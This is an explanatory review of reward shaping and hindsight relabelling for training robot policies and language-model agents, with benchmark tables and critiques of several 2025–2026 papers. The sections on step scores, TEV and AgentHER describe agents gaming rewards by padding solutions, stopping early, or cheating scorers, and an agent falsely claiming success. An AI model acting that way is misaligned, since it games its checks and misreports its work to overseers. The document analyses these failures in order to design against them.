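The main comparison uses LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tasks that keep familiar scenes and objects but change what the robot has to do. All the methods started from the same VLA, π0.5, which succeeded at least occasionally on every task. The team trained with each method on four suites of ten tasks and repeated each run with four random seeds.

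| | GRPO | GRPO with Robometer | GRPO with Learning from Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps to reach GRPO's plateau | about 30 | not reported | 6 |
| Groups kept for training | 20–40% | 20–40% | 70–80% |
| Success on the physical robot after 160 rollouts | 22% | not tested | 56% |

Three of the suites used 64 rollouts per step, so 6 steps take 384 rollouts and 30 steps take 1,920. Relabelling also did better than Robometer's progress scores, and after 40 steps it was ahead of plain GRPO on all four suites. It improved results with two other VLAs too.

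The measure used in the first row gives extra weight to tasks the robot was initially bad at. It divides the current success rate by the initial one and subtracts 1, so a rise from 2 to 20 per cent counts as a gain of 9, and a rise from 50 to 100 per cent as a gain of only 1. The difference between methods can look smaller in raw success rates. On one suite after 20 steps, plain GRPO reached 22.8 per cent and Learning from Hindsight 29.1 per cent.

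Robometer's low share of usable groups probably has to do with how the robot fails. When a robot told to move the container picks up the tape instead, Robometer is trained to score the attempt near 0. If all eight rollouts make such mistakes, an accurate progress model will give them similar scores. Relabelling can use these attempts because they succeed at something else. Progress scores should be more useful when the robot picks up the right object but drops it at different distances from the bowl across rollouts.

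The comparison may also put Robometer at a disadvantage. The training software discards groups with a very low or very high mean reward. When rewards are 0 or 1, this removes groups in which nearly all the rewards are the same. Progress scores can be low on average and still differ, so the same filter could discard groups that had a useful training signal. Robometer is also much smaller, with 4 billion parameters against the relabelling model's 235 billion. A relabelling model with 30 billion parameters kept most of the gain, so the largest model is not essential, but the experiments did not compare judges of equal size.

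Relabelling and scoring took about 155 seconds per training step on a separate machine with eight high-end processors. The extra computation may be worthwhile on a physical robot, where practice is slow and a person has to reset the scene.

The physical test used a Franka arm that had learned nine tasks from 20 demonstrations each. Its new task was to put the green container in the bowl, which it had never managed to do. It often grasped the tape regardless of the instruction. Relabelling turned these mistakes into examples of handling the tape and helped the arm connect names with objects. For both methods, a person judged whether the arm had completed the commanded task.

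The paper's settings list 32 evaluation attempts, so rates of 56 and 22 per cent correspond to 18 and 7 successes. A gap that size is unlikely to come from luck in the evaluation alone. But the team trained each method only once on the robot, so the experiment does not measure how much the result would vary between training runs.

### What the ablations rule out

Relabelling changes several things at once, and any of them might have caused the improvement. It adds new sentences to the training data, brings in a second judge and gives rewards to groups that had none. The team tested these possibilities separately:

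| Change to the method | Result | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the original instruction and keep its rewards | little better than GRPO | more varied wording is enough |
| Keep the original instruction but let the model judge success | little better than GRPO | a different judge is enough |
| Give random rewards | little gain | any difference in rewards is enough |
| Keep the rollouts and rewards but shuffle the new instructions between groups | success on one task fell from 94% to 0% | the instruction need not match the behaviour |

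The shuffling test is the most informative because it leaves the size of every advantage unchanged and breaks only the link between words and actions. It used one simulated task, "close the microwave", at which the original policy never succeeded. With plain GRPO, the success rate stayed at zero. With relabelling, the robot learned from attempts described as "put the mug inside the microwave" and "pull the microwave door open", and its success rate reached 60 per cent by training step 60.

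The team found that the final policy no longer reached for the mug when told to close the door, a mistake that such training might be expected to cause. This suggests that the robot had learned about the door and the microwave from the other tasks and reused that knowledge, but that explanation remains a hypothesis because the experiment measured only behaviour, not what the network had stored.

Using each rollout for more training updates also did not match relabelling, so the benefit is unlikely to have come simply from more training on the same data.

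Relabelling groups with no successes explains only part of the gain. The method did worse when the team relabelled only groups with a mean reward below 0.1, meaning no successes in eight rollouts, than with the usual threshold of 0.8, which includes groups with up to six successes. Relabelling every group was also worse, perhaps because the extra tasks diluted training on the commanded task.

### Repeated failures and wrong labels

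Relabelling depends on the robot failing in different ways. If all eight rollouts approach the same mug and miss it, the model has nothing useful to describe. If all eight put the tape in the bowl, they all succeed at the new instruction and the advantages are 0 again. The team varied the randomness in the robot's movements and found that a moderate amount worked best. Too little made the rollouts too similar, and too much left little behaviour that fitted any sensible instruction.

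The labels also have to be right. Removing any one of three safeguards (the list of objects, the option to answer "Nothing" and the option to be unsure) reduced the gains. Even with these safeguards, one attempt at putting a wine bottle in a bowl received the label "pour the wine bottle's contents into the bowl". The same model writes the instruction and judges whether the rollouts satisfy it, so it may make the same mistake when it awards the reward.

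The results come from one preprint, with one progress model for comparison and one task on a physical robot. The experiments did not combine the two methods. A program could relabel a group and then use a progress model to score the rollouts under the new instruction. This might distinguish between rollouts that the three-value judge scores equally.

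## Language-model agents: partial credit against rewritten tasks

A language-model agent works on a task over many steps, such as searching the web, running commands or editing files. It usually gets a reward only at the end, when a program or another model checks the finished work. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers usually model the training of language models. The state is the request plus all the text so far. Each action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. The reward is typically 0 until the end, and γ is usually 1.

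When trained with GRPO, these agents learn nothing from a group in which every rollout fails, the same problem faced by the robots that follow instructions. Larger groups help, but if an agent succeeds 1 per cent of the time, 79 per cent of groups of 24 rollouts still contain no success.

When the robot's goal was given as a sentence, reward shaping and goal relabelling both relied on a model to judge what the robot had done. When an agent works on a computer, a program can sometimes check files and calculations exactly, so it can measure partial progress or work out what a failed attempt achieved without a model's judgement.

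### A task built backwards from its answer

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, generated 1,170 tasks in which a program can mark unfinished work. In one, the agent receives six months of messy records from a retailer and must turn them into a clean database. The program that creates the task first generates a complete and correct set of records, which the agent never sees. It then writes these to files and damages the files in known ways, such as by duplicating or removing records. The damaged files always contain enough information to recover the original, so the task can be solved, and the correct result of every stage is known.

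After each of the agent's turns, a scorer compares its files with the hidden records and gives each stage of the work a score from 0 to 1. Later stages depend on earlier ones, so the credit for a stage is the lowest score among that stage and everything it depends on. The progress potential is a weighted sum:

Φ(s) = Σ wᵥ × (credit for stage v), with weights wᵥ that add up to 1

Suppose a task has four equally weighted stages, each depending on the one before, with scores of 1, 0.6, 0.9 and 0. The third stage's credit is capped at 0.6 because the second stage scored only 0.6, so the potential is (1 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0)/4 = 0.55. This cap limits how much an agent can earn for a tidy summary of badly cleaned data.

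Hu and colleagues accepted a task only if it passed several automatic checks. The scorer had to assign a potential of 0 to each of fourteen attempts to cheat it, and the potential had to rise steadily to 1 along a correct solution. The second check would have caught the robot program that GPT-4o wrote, whose score dropped when the object reached its goal. The scorer shares no code with the program that decides whether the agent passes, so a bug in one does not carry over to the other.

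The reward for a whole rollout is

R = (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) + 0.25 × Φ(s_T)

where s_T is the final state of the files. A pass requires correct files, for which Φ is 1, so it earns 1.25. A failure earns at most 0.25, so no single failed rollout can outscore a successful one.

Training can still favour a policy that succeeds less often. A policy that passes one time in ten and otherwise makes no progress has an average reward of 0.125, while a policy that never passes but always reaches a potential of 0.6 has an average of 0.15. In general, a policy that always fails but reaches potential f earns more than one that succeeds with probability p and otherwise makes no progress, whenever p is below f/5. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the objective on purpose and that such reversals can happen.

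### Four failures with different amounts of progress

Setting the final potential to zero, as the theorem of Ng and colleagues requires, would have prevented the reversals but also removed the intended learning signal. As with the robots, every rollout from the same start would have received the same total shaping reward, −Φ(s₀), however much work it completed.

For example, four failed rollouts might end with progress of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The starting potential in TEV is 0, because the agent has not yet repaired anything.

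| Final progress | Success reward only | With exact shaping | With 0.25 × final potential | Advantage in the last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | −Φ(s₀) = 0 | 0.05 | −1.34 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −Φ(s₀) = 0 | 0.10 | −0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0 | −Φ(s₀) = 0 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −Φ(s₀) = 0 | 0.20 | 1.34 |

Exact shaping helped in the corridor because Q-learning updates its estimates after each step, and each step had its own shaping reward. Standard GRPO uses only each rollout's total reward. Even with a successful rollout in the group, the advantages would be the same as without shaping.

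The factor of 0.25 has almost no effect in a group where every rollout fails. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a factor of 0.01 would produce nearly the same advantages. The factor matters once a rollout succeeds. If a fifth rollout passes, its advantage is 1.99, and those of the four failures range from −0.66 to −0.33, with the near miss at −0.33. With a success reward alone, all four failures would have an advantage of −0.5. Partial credit therefore makes training discourage the near miss less than the other failures.

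Keeping the final potential can reinforce an approach that cannot succeed. Suppose the rollout with progress of 0.8 got that far by checking every record so slowly that it could never have finished within its limits. In a group of failures it has the highest advantage, so training makes this slow approach more likely.

Scoring every turn separately does not fix the exact version either. In *TEV*'s training, each turn's score is the total reward from that turn onwards, which the program compares with the scores of other rollouts at the same turn. If the final potential were zero, a failed rollout's score at any turn would be minus a quarter of the potential just before that turn. These scores differ between rollouts only because of earlier work. They are the same for every action the agent could take at that point, so they add noise without helping the agent choose an action.

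### Small gains on hard tasks

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on these tasks and tested it on the computing and mathematics part of the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. The share of tasks it solved at least once in five attempts rose from 17 to 28 per cent, matching GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. On a single attempt it solved 16 per cent, still well below their 28 per cent. The percentages reported for each subject fit a total of 18 tasks, in which case the model would have gone from solving three to five.

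Results also improved on other benchmarks. On a set of 22 difficult tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, success on a single attempt rose from 9 to 14 per cent. On a set of 18, it rose from 4 to 10 per cent.

To isolate the effect of the reward, the team trained a smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, in several ways on the same tasks:

| Reward during training | Average score | Solved within five attempts |
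|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 6% |
| Success only | 0.25 | 6% |
| Success plus current progress on every turn | 0.29 | 6% |
| Success plus change in progress | 0.29 | 11% |

The success reward had no effect here, and both kinds of partial credit raised the average score. The evidence that rewarding the change in progress works better than rewarding the current level is much weaker. The average scores are equal, and the difference between 6 and 11 per cent is one task out of 18. The two versions also differed in whether a turn got credit for later progress.

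But if the reward is the current level, an agent that has reached a potential of 0.8 collects 0.8 again on every further turn, like the robot arm that collected a reward for as long as it held its brick. Hu and colleagues found that agents trained this way produced longer attempts and more often ran out of room before they submitted their work.

Even with their preferred reward, submission remained a problem. In one group of eight rollouts by the trained 27-billion-parameter model, two submitted an incomplete database and five ran out of room. The remaining rollout built a complete database but never submitted it, so it failed the task while still earning the full 0.25 for progress.

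### Partial credit in travel planning

Even without a hidden answer, a designer can give credit for each requirement that a result meets. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared such rewards on TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency. The agent uses six tools to search for flights, hotels and restaurants, then writes an itinerary. To succeed, the itinerary must satisfy every commonsense rule, such as including only places in the database, and every limit the customer sets, such as a budget.

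The team tried four rewards with GRPO. The dense reward added up the share of rules met, the share of limits met, one point each for meeting all the rules and all the limits, and a point for success. The semi-sparse reward left out the two shares. The sparse reward gave a point only for success. The staged reward began as the dense reward and changed to the sparse one during training. A successful plan earns every available point, so no failed plan can outscore it under any of the four rewards.

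The models had 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In the table, the first number in each cell is the success rate on 1,000 travel tasks. The second is the average accuracy on seven sets of factual questions, which the agent answered with a Wikipedia search tool it had not trained on.

| Training | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9 / 11.5 | 12.2 / 30.7 | 19.7 / 41.9 |
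| Dense | 33.1 / 24.3 | 47.0 / 31.6 | 62.8 / 36.7 |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1 / 25.6 | 48.2 / 34.2 | 58.9 / 42.9 |
| Sparse | 33.8 / 21.8 | 46.6 / 31.6 | 60.9 / 38.7 |
| Staged | 34.9 / 16.9 | 49.9 / 35.0 | 57.0 / 41.1 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need staged rewards, that the largest model does best with a dense reward, and that a sparse reward alone is not enough. The last claim is stronger than the results support. At every model size, the sparse reward trailed the best reward by only 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. With 1,000 test tasks, each success rate has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, which doesn't include variation between training runs.

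The sparse reward probably did well because success was not very rare. Before reinforcement learning, the models had been trained on 1,198 successful itineraries from a stronger model. At the success rates in the first row of the table, up to 44, 65 and 83 per cent of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success. Before that training, the models succeeded on at most 0.1 per cent of tasks. The study did not compare the rewards on these original models, where partial credit might have mattered much more.

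Partial credit also did not remove the need for easier tasks in training. When the team used the staged reward to train the middle-sized model only on hard requests, the model succeeded on 25.9 per cent of the test tasks. When they trained it on the same number of requests of mixed difficulty, it succeeded on 49.9 per cent. Including easier tasks is another way to make success less rare without changing the reward.

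On the factual questions, the dense reward reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.9 to 36.7 per cent. Wu and colleagues think the density of the reward made the model specialise too narrowly in travel planning. But the sparse reward also reduced accuracy, to 38.7 per cent, while the semi-sparse reward raised it slightly. If density were the main cause, the sparse reward should have done the least harm. Still, the results show that the reward that produces the highest score on the training task can make an agent worse at other tasks.

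### Subgoals on websites

A designer can divide a web task into subgoals. To buy the cheapest red kettle, for example, an agent might search for kettles, filter them by colour, sort them by price and add the first one to the basket. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) first studied how web agents fail and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck partway through nearly half of its attempts. They then trained a smaller model, Gemma3-12B, with extra rewards for reaching subgoals, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

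The model's success rate on WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on simulated websites, rose from 6.4 to 43.0 per cent. The whole training method produced that increase, so the subgoals account for only part of it. The best earlier method for an open model, WebRL, reached 38.4 per cent.

Wang and colleagues write that their subgoal rewards do not bias the agent against its real objective. They also say their method gives up the strict conditions for potential-based shaping, so the 1999 theorem cannot support the first claim. In the kettle example, an agent might earn most of its rewards even if it adds the wrong item to the basket.

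### Step scores that an agent can exploit

A process reward model grades every step of an attempt instead of checking a few subgoals. Yang and colleagues describe two ways to train one. People can label each step as good or bad, or a program can finish the attempt many times from each step and record how often the attempt succeeds. The second method is cheaper, but the survey cites evidence that its labels are often worse. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent can over-optimise such a model, learning to raise the scores without doing the task better.

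If the step scores are added up, an agent can raise its total by padding its solution. Suppose a correct solution has four steps, each scored at 0.9, for a total of 3.6. If the agent adds ten harmless restatements of the problem, each scored at 0.8, the total rises to 11.6. The sum can also favour wrong answers. Nine sound steps at 0.9 and a fatal mistake at 0.1 total 8.2, more than twice the total for the four-step correct solution.

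A proposal from 2025 was to score an attempt by its worst step instead:

| Attempt | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct steps | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| The same steps with ten restatements | 11.6 | 0.83 | 0.8 |
| Nine sound steps and a fatal mistake | 8.2 | 0.82 | 0.1 |

The average removes the benefit of padding, but it barely separates the spoiled attempt from the padded one. The minimum separates them clearly because one wrong step is enough to ruin an answer. But leaving out a step can never lower the minimum, so an agent could score well by taking one safe step and stopping, unless there is also a reward for success. Also, if the model wrongly scores an unusual but correct step 0.1, the whole solution gets 0.1.

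TEV takes the minimum over each stage and its prerequisites, then sums the results over a fixed list of stages. An agent cannot add stages to that list, so it gets no credit for padding.

### Rewriting the request

Relabelling replaces an agent's request with one that its failed attempt satisfies. In arithmetic, a program can compute the new request exactly. Suppose a model has to combine 3, 7 and 25 to make 82 and writes (25 − 7) × 3, which equals 54. If the program changes the target to 54, the answer is correct.

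The program has to calculate the result itself. If the model had written "(25 − 7) × 3 = 82", a program that took the result from this line would record the original task as solved. Changing the target to 54 would not be enough, because the text would still contain a false equation and training on it would teach the model to make the same mistake.

For work on websites there is usually no such calculation. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, used language models to write and check the new requests. The method has four stages:

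1. A classifier identifies why the attempt failed and discards it if it contains a serious error or no useful result.
2. The program lists what the attempt achieved, using only what the websites or tools returned.
3. One model, GPT-4o mini, writes a request that these results would satisfy. A separately trained model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, checks whether the attempt really satisfies it. The first model can try up to three times.
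4. The program turns the new request and the old attempt into training examples.

Ding gives the example of an agent that compares seven suppliers and finds one just above the customer's price limit. The attempt fails, but it would be a good answer to a request to compare the seven prices.

The main experiment used WebArena, a larger set of tasks on simulated websites. GPT-3.5-turbo, which Ding chose because it was weak and would fail in varied ways, produced 3,000 failed attempts and 500 successful ones on 612 tasks. AgentHER accepted new requests for 2,144 of the failures, at a total cost of $2.98. Ding then trained four models and tested them on 200 other tasks:

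| Model | Before training | Trained on successes | Trained with AgentHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | 22.3% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.9% | 29.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 17.8% | 26.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6.5% | 16.4% | 24.8% |

On ToolBench, where agents call online services, the gains over training on successes ranged from 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points.

Accurate relabelling accounted for 6.1 of the 8.7 points that Qwen2.5-7B gained. When the failed attempts had randomly chosen requests instead, the model still reached 20.4 per cent, 2.6 points above the 17.8 per cent from successes alone. Perhaps the extra attempts taught it how to operate the websites. With the robots that follow instructions, by contrast, shuffling the new instructions removed the whole benefit on the task tested.

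### A second judge and a gap in the rule

Three annotators checked a sample of the WebArena labels. With one model as judge, 10 of 169 accepted requests (5.9 per cent) did not fit the attempt. With two judges, 4 of 137 (2.9 per cent) did not fit, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the second judge raised the trained model's success rate by 0.8 points. Removing the confidence threshold had a much larger effect, raising the error rate to 15 per cent and lowering success by 4.2 points.

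Ding writes that both models must accept a request, but the published algorithm contains an exception. If the first model's confidence is slightly below the threshold, the program skips the second model but can still keep the request as a fallback. With the threshold of 0.5 that worked best, a request with a confidence of 0.45 could enter the training data without being checked by the second model, while the second model could reject a request with a confidence of 0.55. Sending fallback requests to the second model too would fix this.

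AgentHER changes the request but not the recorded actions. ECHO (Michael Hu, Benjamin Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) also rewrites the actions. According to Ding, ECHO works while the agent is in use, storing rewritten goals and steps in a memory the agent can consult and leaving the model's weights unchanged. A rewritten attempt can leave out detours, but it may also include steps that would not have worked.

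To compare ECHO with AgentHER, Ding turned ECHO's rewritten attempts into training data. On WebArena, Qwen2.5-7B reached 21.6 per cent when trained on this data and 26.5 per cent with AgentHER. ECHO was not designed for training weights, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well it works in its intended use.

### Requests nobody would make

A request can accurately describe what an agent did and still be useless. If an agent opens three product pages and returns to the home page, the request "open three product pages and return to the home page" matches the attempt exactly, but hardly any customer would ask for that.

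To prevent this, Ding's instructions require the new request to read like a real one and be about as complex as the original. Ding also sorted the accepted requests by topic. They covered 14 of 18 types of task, while the successful attempts covered 11. This shows that the requests were varied, but not that anyone would want to make them. The annotators judged only whether each attempt satisfied its new request. Models trained on these requests did better on benchmark tasks they had not seen, which is better, though indirect, evidence that the requests were realistic.

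In a failed attempt, the agent may also falsely claim success, for example by saying it has booked a hotel when the website displayed an error. If the judge wrote a request to book that hotel based on this claim, training would teach the agent to claim success without achieving it. AgentHER reduces this risk by basing the request on what the websites returned and by discarding attempts in which the agent invented results.

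Those safeguards mainly protect the request, but the agent's reasoning and actions in the training example are still the original ones. In the case of the seven suppliers, the agent may have ended by apologising for missing the price limit, which would be a strange reply to a request without one.

Running the agent again on the new request avoids this problem, because the agent's reasoning and final answer then respond to that request. In *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a task that a failed attempt would have solved, and then gave that task to the agent. About half of the failed attempts became successes this way.

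A second run also tests whether the first result was luck. If an agent picks a hotel at random and it happens to be the cheapest, a judge could correctly say that the attempt satisfies "find the cheapest hotel", but the agent would probably fail if it tried again. However, each relabelled attempt needs a new run, which takes far more compute than asking a model for a label. BREW uses the results to write instructions that the agent can look up, so its benchmark results do not show how well such data would work for training weights.

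### Copying the attempt

AgentHER mainly uses imitation, training the model to produce the recorded attempt when given the new request. It also uses direct preference optimisation, which normally teaches a model to prefer one of two answers to the same request. AgentHER instead pairs the same attempt with both requests and teaches the model that the attempt fits the new request better than the old one. Without this preference training, Qwen2.5-7B reached 24.0 per cent instead of 26.5.

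Imitation loses an important advantage of Hindsight Experience Replay, the ability to find a shorter route than the relabelled attempt took. In the bit-flipping task, a relabelled attempt took four flips to reach a target two flips away. Q-learning could still work out the two-flip route, but a model that imitates the attempt learns all four flips. Similarly, if an attempt on a website opened the wrong menu before the right one, a model that imitates it would learn to do the same.

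Imitation is also open to hindsight bias. In the gamble described earlier, the risky action succeeded in 20 of 100 tries. A perfect judge would accept those 20 as successes and relabel the other 80 with a different request. In the resulting training data, the risky action would succeed every time. Ding proves that a perfect judge accepts only correct examples, but those examples are not necessarily a representative sample of the action's outcomes.

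Repeating the process brought smaller and smaller gains. After the first round, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 26.5 per cent of tasks. Ding then collected new failures from the trained model, relabelled them and trained again. Two further rounds raised success to 27.9 and then 28.2 per cent, while the share of failures that the judges accepted fell from 71.5 to 66.0 per cent. Ding's explanation is that a better agent fails in ways that are harder to relabel.

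Reinforcement learning could use failures as well as successes, but it would have to correct for the change of request. Training with hints has the same problem. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) studies mathematics problems that a model almost never solves. Adding part of a solution to the prompt lets some rollouts succeed, so the group has useful differences in reward. But the model then learns to solve problems with hints, while users will ask it to solve them without hints.

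Their correction multiplies each rollout's effect by the probability of its text without the hint, divided by its probability with the hint. If a model solves a problem with probability p without the hint and q with it, the average multipliers are

p/q for successes and (1 − p)/(1 − q) for failures

For a problem with p = 0.01 and q = 0.5, these are 0.02 and 1.98. The correction removes 98 per cent of the average credit for successes, because the model would rarely have found those solutions by itself. Most of what the model still learns is what to avoid. In practice, the method applies the ratio to each token separately and limits its size, so the effect is less extreme. The method scored an average of 3.9 points higher than plain GRPO across several mathematics benchmarks. With smaller models, hints without the correction did worse than plain GRPO.

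Relabelled attempts need the same kind of correction. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* kept only one step of the correction because the product over all steps was too unstable. A language-model agent's attempt can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so a full correction would be at least as difficult. Imitation avoids the calculation by treating the recorded actions as the right response to the new request.
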